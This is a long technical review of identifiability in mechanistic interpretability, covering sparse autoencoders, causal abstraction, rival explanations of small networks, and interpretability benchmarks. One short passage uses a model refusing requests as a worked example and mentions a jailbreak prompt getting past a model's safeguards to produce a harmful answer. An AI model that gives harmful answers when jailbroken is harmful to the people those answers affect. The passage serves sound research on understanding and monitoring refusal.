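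The guarantee was harder to scale than the computation. The preprint derived it from the nonlinear theorem behind IDOL. In the conference version, Song, Sun and colleagues show that a linear model cannot satisfy one of that theorem's assumptions if concepts influence one another within a token. Their new theorem determines $A$ only up to an arbitrary invertible matrix, which is not enough for steering.

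They add a corollary stating that each concept is identifiable if the estimated $M$ is sparse and every column of the true $M$ is either empty or has a nonzero entry in a row that no other column uses. This is not sufficient. Suppose the second concept's value includes half of the first concept's value at the same token. Then

$$a_1z_1+a_2z_2=\big(a_1+\tfrac12a_2\big)z_1+a_2\big(z_2-\tfrac12z_1\big).$$

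The variables on the right fit the data equally well with $M=0$, meaning that they have no influence on each other within a token. This is sparser than the true $M$, but the first direction is wrong. In practice, Song, Sun and colleagues also penalise $B_\tau$, which may rule out such solutions, but the corollary does not require this penalty.

They then trained the model on 50 million tokens of activations from Pythia-160M. It scored about as well as ordinary SAEs on standard benchmarks and found plausible relations, such as one from "appeals" to a later "affirmed" in legal texts. However, most of the examples used 3,072 features, and the theorem allows at most 768, the number of activation dimensions.

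The recovery score is the coefficient of an expected relation divided by the standard deviation of all coefficients. The score for legal texts was 19.95, compared with 0.54 for a regression on SAE features. But the training penalty pushes most coefficients towards zero, which shrinks the standard deviation and can raise the score without better recovery. The evidence for causal relations is also only statistical, because no experiment changed one concept to see whether a later one changed too.

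### A test with known concepts

In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (December 2025), Mueller, Lee and colleagues tested whether interpretability methods can isolate concepts that the researchers had built into the data. Two of the researchers had also worked on SSAEs. The team generated about 382,000 training sentences from a grammar, labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They then varied the correlation between scientific topics and positive sentiment in the training data, and tested the methods on sentences without that correlation.

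Probes trained on labels identified the concepts best at correlations up to 0.9. SSAEs and TopK SAEs were generally the best methods that needed no labels. Most SAE features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over several features. A probe generally needed about ten of these features to reach its full accuracy.

The SSAE's MCC stayed stable even when the correlation between the two concepts was 1, and Mueller and colleagues say the SSAE's theory predicts this. But with a correlation of 1, the concepts always change together in the training pairs, so the theorem gives no guarantee and the stability must have another cause.

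The steering results were much worse. For each concept value, such as "past tense", they amplified the feature that correlated with it most and used probes on the last layer to measure the effects. Their selectivity score divides the effect on the target by the sum of the effects on all values of the other three concepts:

| Method | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.1 | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.9 | Gemma-2-2B, correlation 0.1 | Gemma-2-2B, correlation 0.9 |
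|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| TopK SAE | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

A score of 0.29 means the side effects added up to more than three times the intended effect. Since each sum covers about eight other values, a typical side effect was around 40% of the intended effect. Selectivity did not consistently fall as the correlation rose, so correlated training data cannot be the main cause of the side effects.

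Steering two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so interactions between features do not explain the side effects either. For SSAEs this additivity was almost inevitable, because the steering and the probes are both linear and both operate on the last layer.

The ambiguous gender direction shows one way that features can detect concepts well but steer them badly. An SSAE that learns $a_2-\beta a_1$ instead of $a_2$ can still compute exactly the right code for gender, so the feature would correlate perfectly with gender. But adding its direction changes the language too. The MCC tests only the codes, so it can be perfect even when the directions are mixed.

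The experiment did not satisfy the assumptions of the theorem about sparse shifts, so these results do not refute it. The concepts were categorical, and the SSAE's training pairs were random sentences that also differed in wording. A fair test would need pairs that differ only in a few graded concepts. Anyone who can construct such pairs could often also label the concepts and train a probe instead.

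## Does causal abstraction show which algorithm a network runs?

Even a perfectly isolated concept would not explain how a network arrives at its answers. Interpretability researchers often make the larger claim that a network solves a task by running a particular algorithm. Causal abstraction is a theory of what would make such a claim true. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) treat the network and the algorithm as two descriptions of one process, and ask whether experiments on the network have the results that the algorithm predicts. This raises another identifiability question, which is whether a different algorithm could pass the same test.

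### Experiments on two models at once

Both descriptions are causal models, meaning sets of variables with a rule for computing each variable from others. The variables in the low-level model are neurons, while the high-level model has only a few variables, each with a meaning. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value and recomputes the later variables.

An alignment map links the two models. It assigns a separate group of neurons to each high-level variable and translates the group's activations into values of that variable. Some neurons may have no counterpart. Let $N_i$ be the network under an intervention $i$, $\omega(i)$ the matching intervention on the algorithm $A$, and $\tau$ the translation of all the activations. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

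$$\tau\big(\mathrm{run}(N_i)\big)=\mathrm{run}\big(A_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

for every intervention $i$ that has a counterpart.

Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions. They run the network on a "base" input, but replace one group of activations with the values those activations take on a "source" input. They then do the same to the corresponding variable in the algorithm. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of replacements after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

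Take a task with four binary inputs, where the answer is "true" if $x_1=x_2$ and $x_3=x_4$, or if neither equality holds. An obvious algorithm computes $Y_1$ (whether $x_1=x_2$) and $Y_2$ (whether $x_3=x_4$), then checks whether $Y_1=Y_2$. A small network, adapted from Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, has the hidden units

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\quad h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_4),\quad h_4=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_4-x_3).$$

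The network outputs "true" if the score $|(h_1+h_2)-(h_3+h_4)|-0.99\,(h_1+h_2+h_3+h_4)$ is zero or less. The alignment assigns $h_1$ and $h_2$ to $Y_1$, which is true when both are zero.

| Run | $Y_1$, $Y_2$ | Algorithm's answer | $h_1,\dots,h_4$ | Score | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input (1, 1, 1, 0) | true, false | false | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | false |
| Source input (0, 1, 1, 1) | false, true | false | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.01 | false |
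| Base, with $Y_1$ from the source | false, false | true | 0, 1, 1, 0 | −1.98 | true |

After the interchange, both models answer "true", although neither input gives that answer by itself. The replaced activations therefore did not simply carry over the source's answer. The two models agree for all 256 pairs of inputs, so the accuracy is 1.

Trained networks are less tidy. In a network trained on a version of this task, no groups of neurons matched the algorithm's variables, but a rotation of the activations revealed a match. The method that finds such rotations is distributed alignment search. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations for the base and source inputs, it computes

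$$h'=R^\top\big[(I-P)\,R\,h_b+P\,R\,h_s\big],$$

where $R$ is an orthogonal matrix and $P$ selects a few of the rotated coordinates. Gradient descent adjusts $R$, leaving the network's weights alone, until the network's answers after interchanges match the algorithm's.

Geiger and colleagues describe most interpretability methods in these terms. The methods differ in which variables they work on and what they do to them:

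| Method | Variables | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Neurons, attention heads or whole layers | Replace their values with those from another input |
| Distributed alignment search | Coordinates after a learned rotation | Make the same replacement, then rotate back |
| Sparse autoencoder | Learned features | Remove a feature or change its activation |
| Steering | A direction in activation space | Add a fixed vector to what the network computed |

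An ordinary intervention discards the rule that computes a neuron's value. Steering keeps that rule and adds something to its output, so causal abstraction theory includes it by counting any change to the rules as an intervention. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) fit the theory less well, because it requires an invertible change of variables and SAEs do not reconstruct activations exactly.

Two algorithms can both be abstractions of the same network without conflict if one is a coarser version of the other. For example, an algorithm that computes only $Y_1$ and then does the rest in one step also fits the network above. Identifiability is in doubt only if contradictory algorithms fit equally well.

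### Thousands of explanations for six hidden neurons

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues looked for such contradictions in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They tested two common research strategies. The first looks for a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers by itself, and then interprets its neurons. The second starts from an algorithm and looks for neurons that match its variables.

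| Question | Result for one XOR network |
|---|---|
| How many circuits compute XOR perfectly? | 85 |
| How many interpretations as logic gates does each circuit have? | 536 on average |
| How many of the two algorithms tested reach an interchange accuracy of 1? | Both |
| In how many ways do these algorithms map onto the neurons? | 159 |

A single neuron illustrates why there are so many interpretations. If a neuron computes $x_1+2x_2$ from binary inputs, its activation is 0, 1, 2 or 3. If activations above a chosen boundary count as 1 and the rest as 0, the neuron is an OR gate when the boundary is between 0 and 1, a copy of $x_2$ when it is between 1 and 2, and an AND gate when it is between 2 and 3. Every neuron can be interpreted in several ways like this, and the number of possible interpretations of the network is multiplied with each one.

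Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The true counts are higher, since the search skipped the largest circuits.

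Some of these explanations don't actually conflict. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But if one layer passes a value to the next, an intervention at either layer can work, and both locations are correct. The more serious finding is that two different algorithms fitted the same network perfectly.

Rival explanations also arise unusually easily for XOR, because it has only four possible inputs (apart from added noise). When the researchers trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though it levelled off after four gates. A language model performs far more tasks, which might reduce the ambiguity further. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. The researchers argue that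 anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why.

### A map that does the network's work

These rivals arose even though the mappings used the network's own neurons as variables. An example from Geiger, Harding and Icard shows that more flexible mappings make the problem worse. Their network for the equality task has two hidden units. The first, $d_1$, is 1 if $x_1=x_2$ and 0 otherwise. The second, $d_2$, computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step, and the output copies $d_2$. The network never compares $Y_1$ with $Y_2$, and $d_1$ has no effect on the answer.

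The same activations can also be described by two new variables, $b_1=d_1$ and $b_2$, which is 1 if $d_1=d_2$ and 0 otherwise. This description is invertible, because $d_2$ is 1 exactly when $b_1=b_2$. The base input (1, 1, 1, 0) gives $d=(1,0)$ and $b=(1,0)$. Taking $b_1=0$ from the source input (0, 1, 1, 1) changes $b$ to $(0,0)$. This translates back to $d=(0,1)$, so the network answers "true", as the algorithm predicts. Every other interchange works too. But the final comparison takes place in the translation from $b$ to $d$, and the network only copies the result.

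No linear map could achieve this, because swapping a linear coordinate changes $d_2$ by an amount that depends only on the difference between the source and base activations. Here the same difference would have to change $d_2$ from 0 to 1 for one base input and from 1 to 0 for another.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that such maps nearly always exist. If the alignment map can be any invertible function within each layer, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, under four further conditions:

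- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- In every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
- From every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible answer.
- The network has at least one neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in a suitable order, and a spare neuron in every layer.

The conditions are mild. For example, the researchers prove that a transformer with random weights and unlimited numerical precision almost surely satisfies the second one.

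The proof constructs the map one layer at a time. Each algorithm variable has one coordinate that stores its value, and the spare coordinates keep the information about earlier variables. An interchange combines coordinates from different inputs, and the map must assign an activation vector to each combination. Only countably many combinations can arise, but there are uncountably many vectors, so the map can send each combination to a vector from which the rest of the network happens to produce the answer the algorithm requires.

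### Perfect scores on untrained networks

A map that exists in theory might be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map. The first used single neurons, the second rotations, as in distributed alignment search, and the third reversible neural networks, which can compute complicated invertible functions.

On the equality task, the rotations worked well in the first two layers of a trained network but much less well in the third, while the non-linear maps were nearly perfectly accurate in all three. The conclusion that the network computes the two equalities early and then discards them would therefore depend on the choice of map. The non-linear maps also reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

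The second task was indirect object identification. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. The researchers tested this algorithm on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps aligned it with untrained models of every size with perfect accuracy. They also aligned it, less accurately, with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task.

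These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. They are possible because the map affects the answer only during an interchange. Otherwise, the map and its inverse cancel, and the network gives its own answer. Geiger and colleagues note that if the base and source inputs are always identical, interchange accuracy equals ordinary accuracy on the task. Including such pairs in the test would therefore expose an untrained network, but not one that solves the task by a different algorithm.

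One algorithm, which copies the first object in the equality task into a variable and then computes the answer from it, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the activations contained the necessary information but that the reversible networks were too small to use it.

In the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, while an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start. The usual reading of these experiments therefore depends on the linear representation hypothesis. If the network stores each variable in a linear subspace, a researcher can require the map to be linear, and a linear map can do little of the computation itself. Without that assumption, nothing limits how much of the algorithm the map may contain.

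Sutter and colleagues point out that this is circular, because an experiment that assumes linear encoding cannot also establish it. It also conflicts with an aim of the original theory, because Geiger and colleagues considered the linear hypothesis too restrictive and wanted researchers to be free to propose any decomposition of a network and let experiments refute it. But the theorem implies that if all decompositions are allowed, interchange experiments cannot refute any algorithm that meets the theorem's conditions.

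### Can a principle restrict the maps?

Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that philosophers have met this problem before. Putnam in 1988 and Searle in 1992 argued that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. Many philosophers replied that an implementation must also reproduce the computation's causal structure. The new theorem shows that this requirement is not enough to solve the problem.

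They solve this by defining implementation relative to a class of permitted maps. They accept that if the maps are unrestricted, a network implements every algorithm the theorem covers, and that the corresponding interventions would really control its answers. But they deny that every implementation explains the network's behaviour. A good explanation should predict what the network will do on new inputs or after further training, and a map can support such predictions only if it uses variables that are natural for the network.

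This reasonably explains what is wrong with contrived maps, but not which maps to permit. The main argument for linear maps is that later layers can easily read linearly encoded information. Geiger, Harding and Icard call this a heuristic, and expect the right restriction to vary between systems and tasks. They also know of no pretrained language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, but this is weak evidence because most of the searches they cite assumed linearity. Someone has to choose which transformations count as mere changes of description, as Yao and colleagues argued about linear representations.

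They also suggest that the contrived maps are very hard to find, since even multi-layer reversible networks failed to learn them. But this failure occurred only with the algorithm that stayed near 50%, and the same kind of map succeeded with the other algorithms, including on random networks.

Even a justified restriction would not make explanations unique. Méloux and colleagues used no rotation or other recoding, which is stricter than allowing any linear map, and two algorithms still fitted the network perfectly.

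### Does testing on new inputs help?

A map that has only memorised its training examples should fail on new inputs. The maps that Sutter and colleagues trained worked on held-out examples, even for random networks, but their accuracy was low when the test sentences contained only names that had not occurred in training. A random split of the data is therefore too easy a test. Changing something irrelevant to the algorithm between training and testing, such as the names, can expose a contrived map.

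Geiger, Harding and Icard also cite some positive evidence from Huang and colleagues, who located an algorithm's variables with linear maps and used them to predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task. In one task, the model must say whether a price lies between two numbers, and an altered version might give the price in Turkish lira instead of dollars. Models tended to answer correctly when they matched the new input to the old algorithm. There is no obvious reason why contrived maps would support such predictions.

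Testing a network on new inputs cannot always distinguish between rival explanations of it. The XOR networks have only four possible inputs, and the researchers had already used all of them. For such a network, the explanations can differ in their predictions only if someone extends the task or the set of interventions.

### Accepting more than one explanation

Méloux and colleagues also consider the view that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts a network's behaviour and shows how to change it. Similarly, physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different entities but always make the same predictions.

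The comparison supports the view only when the explanations agree about everything a researcher cares about. In the two-unit network, both descriptions correctly predict the results of the interchanges, but only one correctly predicts that changing $d_1$ alone has no effect. Makelov and colleagues raised a similar concern about language models in 2023, arguing that a swap can change an answer by activating a pathway that is dormant in normal use. Wu and colleagues replied that such a swap still allows prediction and control. That may be enough for editing a model's answers, but not for knowing how the unedited model will behave in a new situation.

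One could seek a unique explanation by preferring the smallest circuit, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different explanation. They find it more promising to require a causal justification for everything an explanation leaves out. Their own test ran each circuit in isolation, so it didn't check whether the rest of the network also contributed to the answers.

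### Finding where an explanation fails

In practice, most alignments are only partly accurate, and an accuracy such as 78% is hard to interpret. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, look for the inputs on which an explanation works. They connect two inputs if interchanges between them succeed in both directions, then search for groups in which at least 98% of pairs are connected. They then train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

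Researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 small to compute $(o_1\wedge o_2)\vee o_3$ from three true-or-false conditions. The formula $(o_1\vee o_3)\wedge(o_2\vee o_3)$ always gives the same answer, so they could not tell from the model's outputs which one it uses. An alignment for the final answer at an early position had an accuracy of about 0.78. This alignment separated the inputs where $o_1\wedge o_2$ is false from those where it is true, which suggested that $o_1\wedge o_2$ was a missing variable. They then searched for that variable, found an almost perfect alignment, and concluded that the model uses the first formula.

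This is good evidence that the model computes $o_1\wedge o_2$. To exclude the second formula, one would also have to search for $o_1\vee o_3$ and fail to find it, because the XOR networks show that two algorithms can fit the same network.

The method also found where an explanation of Gemma-2-2B-Instruct failed. Given ten short statements about who did what, the model seemed to retrieve a fact by the position of its statement, but this explanation worked only for the first three positions and the last. A classifier that used only the position identified new inputs on which 90% of interchanges succeeded, compared with 98% for one that used SAE features.

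However, high accuracy within a group is informative only if the variable takes different values there. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, Li and colleagues tried to isolate the language spoken in a city. Overall accuracy was only 14.3%, but it was about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so an intervention with no effect would also succeed. The researchers rightly treat this as a failure of the alignment.

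### Comparing algorithms without naming them

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask the easier question of whether two networks run the same algorithm, whatever it is. For each network, they create variants by altering components that don't contribute to the task. They measure how well a linear map relates the internal representations of different networks. If a variant of the first network is no closer to the original than to the second network, they count this as evidence of a shared algorithm.

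To calibrate the method, they wrote six algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10, four by sorting the list and two by counting its elements. They built a transformer by hand for each algorithm and generated 100 variants of each transformer. Networks with the same algorithm had high similarity scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. However, the variants of each algorithm may be similar partly because they came from the same transformer. Independently written versions of the same algorithm would be a harder test.

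On indirect object identification, the average score was 0.73 between Pythia models, 0.92 between GPT-2 models, and 0.13 between models from different families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. But the families also differ in architecture and training data, which could make their representations less similar even if they ran the same algorithm.

The method does not require choosing between named algorithms, but other sources of ambiguity remain. Applying it requires knowing which components belong to the circuit, and the XOR network had 85 perfect circuits. The method also measures similarity by linear maps, so two networks running the same algorithm would appear to run different ones if their encodings of its variables were related non-linearly.

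## What did this work change in interpretability practice?

An interpretability researcher who took the identifiability results seriously would train a sparse autoencoder more than once, choose a geometry deliberately, and say which rival explanations the evidence does not rule out. Four signs show how far the field has adopted these practices: what researchers measure, which autoencoders they train by default, how they word their claims, and which tools the large laboratories use.

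### A hypothesis more cited than analysed

Lee and colleagues searched Google Scholar for papers that contain the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" and found 11 new ones in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. They trace the rise to the 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, which is about superposition rather than identifiability. The counts also have no baseline, so part of the rise may reflect the growth of interpretability research.

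In their sorting of the literature, 38 papers assume the linear representation hypothesis to justify a method, such as a linear probe or a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Only four support it with theoretical analysis, and six offer counterexamples. The 38 papers differ in how they treat the hypothesis, and one, by Sutter and colleagues, shows what goes wrong in causal abstraction without it.

A citation of this kind doesn't show that the cited theorem applies to the layer under study, or that the authors would have worked differently without it. Even a careful author can adopt a paper's hypothesis but leave out its mathematical results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long review of the field, cites Park and colleagues for the hypothesis. The review defines a single direction $\phi$ that changes the model's behaviour when added to an activation $h$, and whose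 ordinary dot product with the activation, $\phi^\top h$, measures how strongly the concept is present. Park and colleagues proved that these two uses generally need different vectors, related by the causal inner product.

Someone choosing an interpretability method most needs to know when the linear representation hypothesis holds, but only one entry in the survey examines this. Merullo and colleagues found that a model tends to represent a relation linearly if its pairs often occur together in the training text, as countries and their capitals do. They did not find the same linear structure for pairs that rarely occur together, such as companies and their chief executives.

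### What the benchmarks measure

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) evaluates more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight metrics. These cover reconstruction, automatic interpretability scores, detection of known concepts, feature absorption, and several tests of whether changing a few features affects one concept and leaves others alone. None of the metrics compares two training runs. The researchers required metrics to be reproducible, meaning that the same SAE should always get the same score. They also wanted every evaluation to finish within one or two hours, and comparing seeds requires training a second SAE.

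Leaving stability out of the metrics can affect which SAE a researcher chooses. Other designs beat the ReLU SAE on five of the eight metrics, but Gerasimov and colleagues found ReLU to be the most stable across seeds. Training length raises a similar problem, because many scores had reached most of their final value after 50 million tokens, while Ghosh and colleagues found that an SAE's features were still far from settled at that point. Karvonen and colleagues did warn that small numerical gains late in training might hide larger qualitative ones.

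The benchmark's results nevertheless support one of the theory's main lessons, that reconstruction error is a poor guide to a dictionary's quality. At the usual levels of sparsity, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics, although they reconstructed activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. This evidence comes from tests on practical tasks and does not rely on an identifiability theorem.

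Causal abstraction has had a more direct effect. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, and one of its two tracks scores methods by interchange intervention accuracy. In one task, the proposed algorithm adds two-digit numbers and stores the carried 1 in a variable. For the base input 17 + 25, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. Replacing that carry with the one from 30 + 47, which is 0, changes the algorithm's answer to 32. A method succeeds if it finds a part of the language model where the same replacement also changes the model's answer to 32.

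The table gives the average accuracy across layers, in per cent, for the carry and for a variable that stores the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice science question.

| Units that the method replaces | Answer position, Gemma-2-2B | Answer position, Llama-3.1-8B | Carry, Gemma-2-2B | Carry, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions from distributed alignment search | 76 | 74 | 31 | 54 |
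| Selected neurons | 63 | 69 | 33 | 47 |
| Selected SAE features | 54 | 55 | 32 | 38 |

SAE features did no better than neurons, and often did worse. All three methods used the proposed algorithm as a training signal, so a lack of supervision in choosing the features doesn't explain the result. The SAEs, however, came from published collections and weren't trained for these tasks.

The benchmark is good evidence that causal abstraction changed what some researchers measure. Geiger, one of its two lead authors, had also developed the theory, but the benchmark had 23 authors from about a dozen institutions, and the organisers of a 2025 workshop competition adopted it.

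However, the benchmark does not account for the later results on non-uniqueness. It scores each proposed algorithm on its own, without testing whether a rival would score equally well. It also accepts non-linear maps between activations and variables. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entries using non-linear functions or multilayer perceptrons in training brought substantial improvements. These entries may have found the variables more accurately, or their maps may have performed more of the computation, as the non-linear maps did when Sutter and colleagues aligned an algorithm with untrained models. The hidden test set for indirect object identification provides one safeguard by using names that do not occur in the public data. Running each entry on a randomly initialised model would be a stronger check.

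### Which autoencoders people train

According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, most research on SAEs tries to lower reconstruction error at a given sparsity, and researchers generally judge identifiability subjectively, by checking whether features match human concepts.

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope for its Gemma 2 models and Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3. Both are collections of JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate activation threshold for each feature. Llama Scope, a collection for Llama-3.1-8B, uses TopK SAEs. Barez and colleagues compare the common designs by reconstruction, tuning effort and suitability for different layers. Their comparison does not include the archetypal SAE, from 2025, or the identifiable SAE, which did not appear at a conference until 2026.

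*SAELens* by Bloom, Tigges and colleagues (2024), a widely available software library, overlaps somewhat with identifiability research. Its documentation includes tutorials on training SAEs and comparing designs on synthetic data, where the true features are known. None of the five tutorial titles mentions comparing training runs, but this is weak evidence that users don't compare them, because they could do so without a tutorial.

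The 2026 review gives identifiability less than a page of its main text of about 120 pages, in a subsection that cites Klindt and colleagues. None of the six research orientations it describes is named after the topic. But its practical advice is close to what Song and colleagues asked for in 2025. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error, and presenting an SAE's features as one valid approximate decomposition rather than the true features. They add that few comparisons between SAE designs have checked whether the differences are larger than those between seeds of the same design.

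Another response to the problem is to change the language model. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned one together with its SAE while pushing the SAE's atoms to be orthogonal, because sparse codes are easier to identify when atoms overlap less. The resulting features describe the fine-tuned model, so this approach is better suited to building interpretable models than to auditing existing ones.

### Why laboratories looked beyond sparse autoencoders

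The best-known change of direction came in March 2025, when Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority. This had little to do with identifiability theorems. The team reported that ordinary linear probes were better than SAE features at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, especially on kinds of prompts that had not appeared in training.

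Two months earlier, Wu and colleagues had published AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models. Prompting was the best way to steer, and simple differences between average activations were among the best ways to detect concepts. SAEs were not competitive at either task. These results gave researchers a reason to stop using SAEs, whether or not SAE features were unique.

Google DeepMind continued some work on SAEs and later released Gemma Scope 2. Anthropic researchers turned to cross-layer transcoders, which Barez and colleagues describe in detail. An SAE represents the activations at one point in a network but not the computation that produces them. A cross-layer transcoder learns sparse features that predict the outputs of the network's feedforward blocks, and each feature can contribute to several later layers. This lets researchers trace how features influence one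 another.

Transcoders have practical problems of their own. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the feedforward blocks of an 18-layer model with transcoder outputs, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of the prompts. Training a set of transcoders for Gemma-2-9B took about 3,844 hours of H100 compute. Switching to transcoders also doesn't solve the identifiability problem, because a transcoder still learns a sparse dictionary, and several dictionaries might fit the same computation.

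By the end of 2025, researchers were calling a broader change of attitude *pragmatic interpretability*. In the version Nanda and colleagues defend, a research team chooses a measurable task whose solution would help with an ultimate goal, such as safety, and judges methods by their results on that task. The team does not need to decide whether a feature is real, but interpretability methods must also compete with methods that do not use the model's internals. In one 2026 study that Barez and colleagues cite, tools that read activations gave AI agents no advantage over reading transcripts when predicting how a model would behave in altered situations.

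Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) reply in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that success on a substitute task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would solve that task but fail at the real goal. They see this as an identifiability requirement, and argue that SAE probes failed on new kinds of data because the training data had not determined which features should generalise.

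Their reply explains why a good score may not be enough. It does less to explain Google DeepMind's result, because the linear probes that beat the SAEs had no identifiability guarantee either and were trained on the same kind of data. Identifiability theory gave a reason to think the SAE features might fail, but no reason to expect the probes to succeed.

### Refusal on the causal ladder

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues want authors to specify three things. The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question. The intervention class is the manipulations the claim covers, such as replacing the activations at one layer. The equivalence class is the set of hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well.

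They match questions with evidence using computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactuals. Their example is a language model that refuses some requests. Let $h$ be its activations at one layer, and let $y=1$ if it refuses.

On the rung of association, a researcher asks whether $h$ predicts refusal:

$$p(y\mid h)\neq p(y).$$

A successful probe shows that one can decode refusal from this layer, but not that the model uses that information. An earlier layer might detect something else, such as violent words, that affects both $h$ and the refusal.

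On the rung of intervention, the researcher replaces the activations with chosen values $\tilde h$ and checks whether refusals become more or less common:

$$p\big(y\mid \mathrm{do}(h:=\tilde h)\big)\neq p(y).$$

The symbol "do" means that the researcher sets the value instead of waiting for it to occur. If the rate changes, intervening at this layer affects refusal under the tested conditions. The model might also control refusal elsewhere, and the intervention might fail on a new kind of jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's safeguards.

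A counterfactual question concerns one event. Suppose a jailbreak $x_0$ produced the activations $h_0$ and a harmful answer. The researcher asks for a value $\tilde h$ such that

$$y_{h\leftarrow\tilde h}(x_0)=1,$$

meaning that the model would have refused this same prompt if its activations had been $\tilde h$. An answer applies to that run only. Extending it to other prompts requires further assumptions.

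Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue that interpretability experiments seldom support counterfactual claims, because they lack a structural model that specifies what stays fixed. This seems too strict for questions about activations, since a network with known weights is already a complete causal model of its own output. Researchers can rerun the same prompt with different activations, hold fixed the random choices used to sample tokens, and observe what the output would have been.

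Identifiability matters for questions about concepts, even though the experimenter has full control of the network. For example, to find out whether a model would have refused a request if it had recognised it as harmful, the experimenter must know which change in activations corresponds to recognition. Several changes may fit the evidence equally well but lead to different answers.

Different uses of a representation require different degrees of identifiability. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues suggest that a binary classifier needs a representation identified only up to an invertible linear map and a shift, since these preserve linear separability. Steering may require identifying the subspace that belongs to a concept, and editing a single piece of knowledge may require identifying individual coordinates. A theorem whose guarantee is too weak for editing may therefore be strong enough for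 monitoring.

### How often the wording exceeds the evidence

The same paper includes a pilot study of 50 interpretability papers from 2021 to 2026. Language models assigned a rung to each claim's wording and a rung to the method behind it. In 53.5% of the 185 claims (95% confidence interval roughly 44% to 63%), the wording was on a higher rung than the method. The share was about the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain it. The rate averaged 64% in papers on circuit discovery and 35% in applied work.

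These numbers depend heavily on how one reads a few common words. The study treats "encodes", "represents" and "the circuit" as counterfactual claims. If a researcher trains a probe and writes that a layer "encodes" sentiment, the study counts a gap of two rungs, though many readers would take the word to mean only that the information is present. The study also ignores hedges such as "may encode" when assigning a rung. Reclassifying 12 claims whose gap came only from conventional wording lowers the overall figure to 47%.

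Seven language models repeated the annotation with moderate agreement (0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but shared training data could give them the same biases. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues caution that a gap does not make a finding wrong. One of their examples of inflated wording is a paper whose results several groups have replicated.

### A proposal to disclose assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose a reporting rule. It borrows from econometrics, where authors who claim a causal effect normally explain which assumptions allow them to infer it. Under their proposal, a paper should:

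- state in the abstract whether its claim is causal;
- name the strategy that identifies the cause;
- list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each;
- test each core assumption, show how sensitive the result is to it, or say what finding would count against it;
- explain how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail.

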